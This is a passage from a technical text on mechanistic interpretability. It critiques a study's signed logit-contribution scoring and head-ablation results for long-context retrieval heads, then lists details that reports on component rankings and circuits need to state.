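Even a correct signed contribution may not predict which components a task needs. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, a study from July 2026, looked for heads that find a fact buried in a long text (the "needle") when the question shares no words with it. For each head, it adds up the contributions to the answer token from the positions inside the needle, $\Phi^+$, and subtracts those from everywhere else, $\Phi^-$, rescaled to the same length:

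$$S = \Phi^{+} - \Phi^{-} .$$

When the researchers ablated the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.401 to 0.000. They then ablated the heads with the most negative scores, whose contributions were equally large in absolute terms. In the models they tested, performance stayed near its original level, much as it did after they removed random heads. So the size of a head's contribution to the answer did not determine whether retrieval depended on it.

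The study interprets a negative $S$ as support for the answer from outside the needle, not as a negative contribution. But under the formula, a head that reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative $S$. Some of the heads that were removed without harm could therefore have been suppressors, whose removal would not be expected to hurt.

The ablation also replaced each head's query with an average one, which changes where the head attends but doesn't stop it from writing to the residual stream. A head that collects roughly the same information from all over the text might contribute nearly as much after the ablation. The experiment shows that retrieval didn't need those heads to attend precisely, which is weaker than showing that it didn't need their contributions. In a separate check by activation patching, only two of the ten top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, and three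 of ten in Gemma-3-12B, were also among the ten with the largest individual effects. The study therefore treats its heads as important as a group.

### What to report

Someone who wants to check a ranking or a circuit needs enough detail to see what happened to the opposing components. A report should therefore state:

- Whether the ranking used signed, positive or absolute scores, and where the largest negative components ended up. If the method takes absolute values along the way, as GradDrop does, the signs need a separate measurement.
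- The denominator of every percentage: the net, the positive total, the gross, or the gap between the full and the fully ablated model. The positive and negative totals should appear beside it, along with the order of averaging and dividing.
- The output direction. This means the token or pair of tokens, any centring, and whether the normalization scale stayed at its clean value.
- The ablation value and the prompts it came from. Miller and colleagues would add the size of the units, whether the ablation acts on components or edges, the token positions, whether the test breaks a clean run or restores a corrupted one, and whether it alters the circuit or everything outside it.
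- The results of joint tests. For a circuit with strong components on both sides, these are the effects of removing the supporters, the opponents and both together. The circuit's performance with and without its negative components belongs here too, since a score above 1 may only mean that the analyst left them out.
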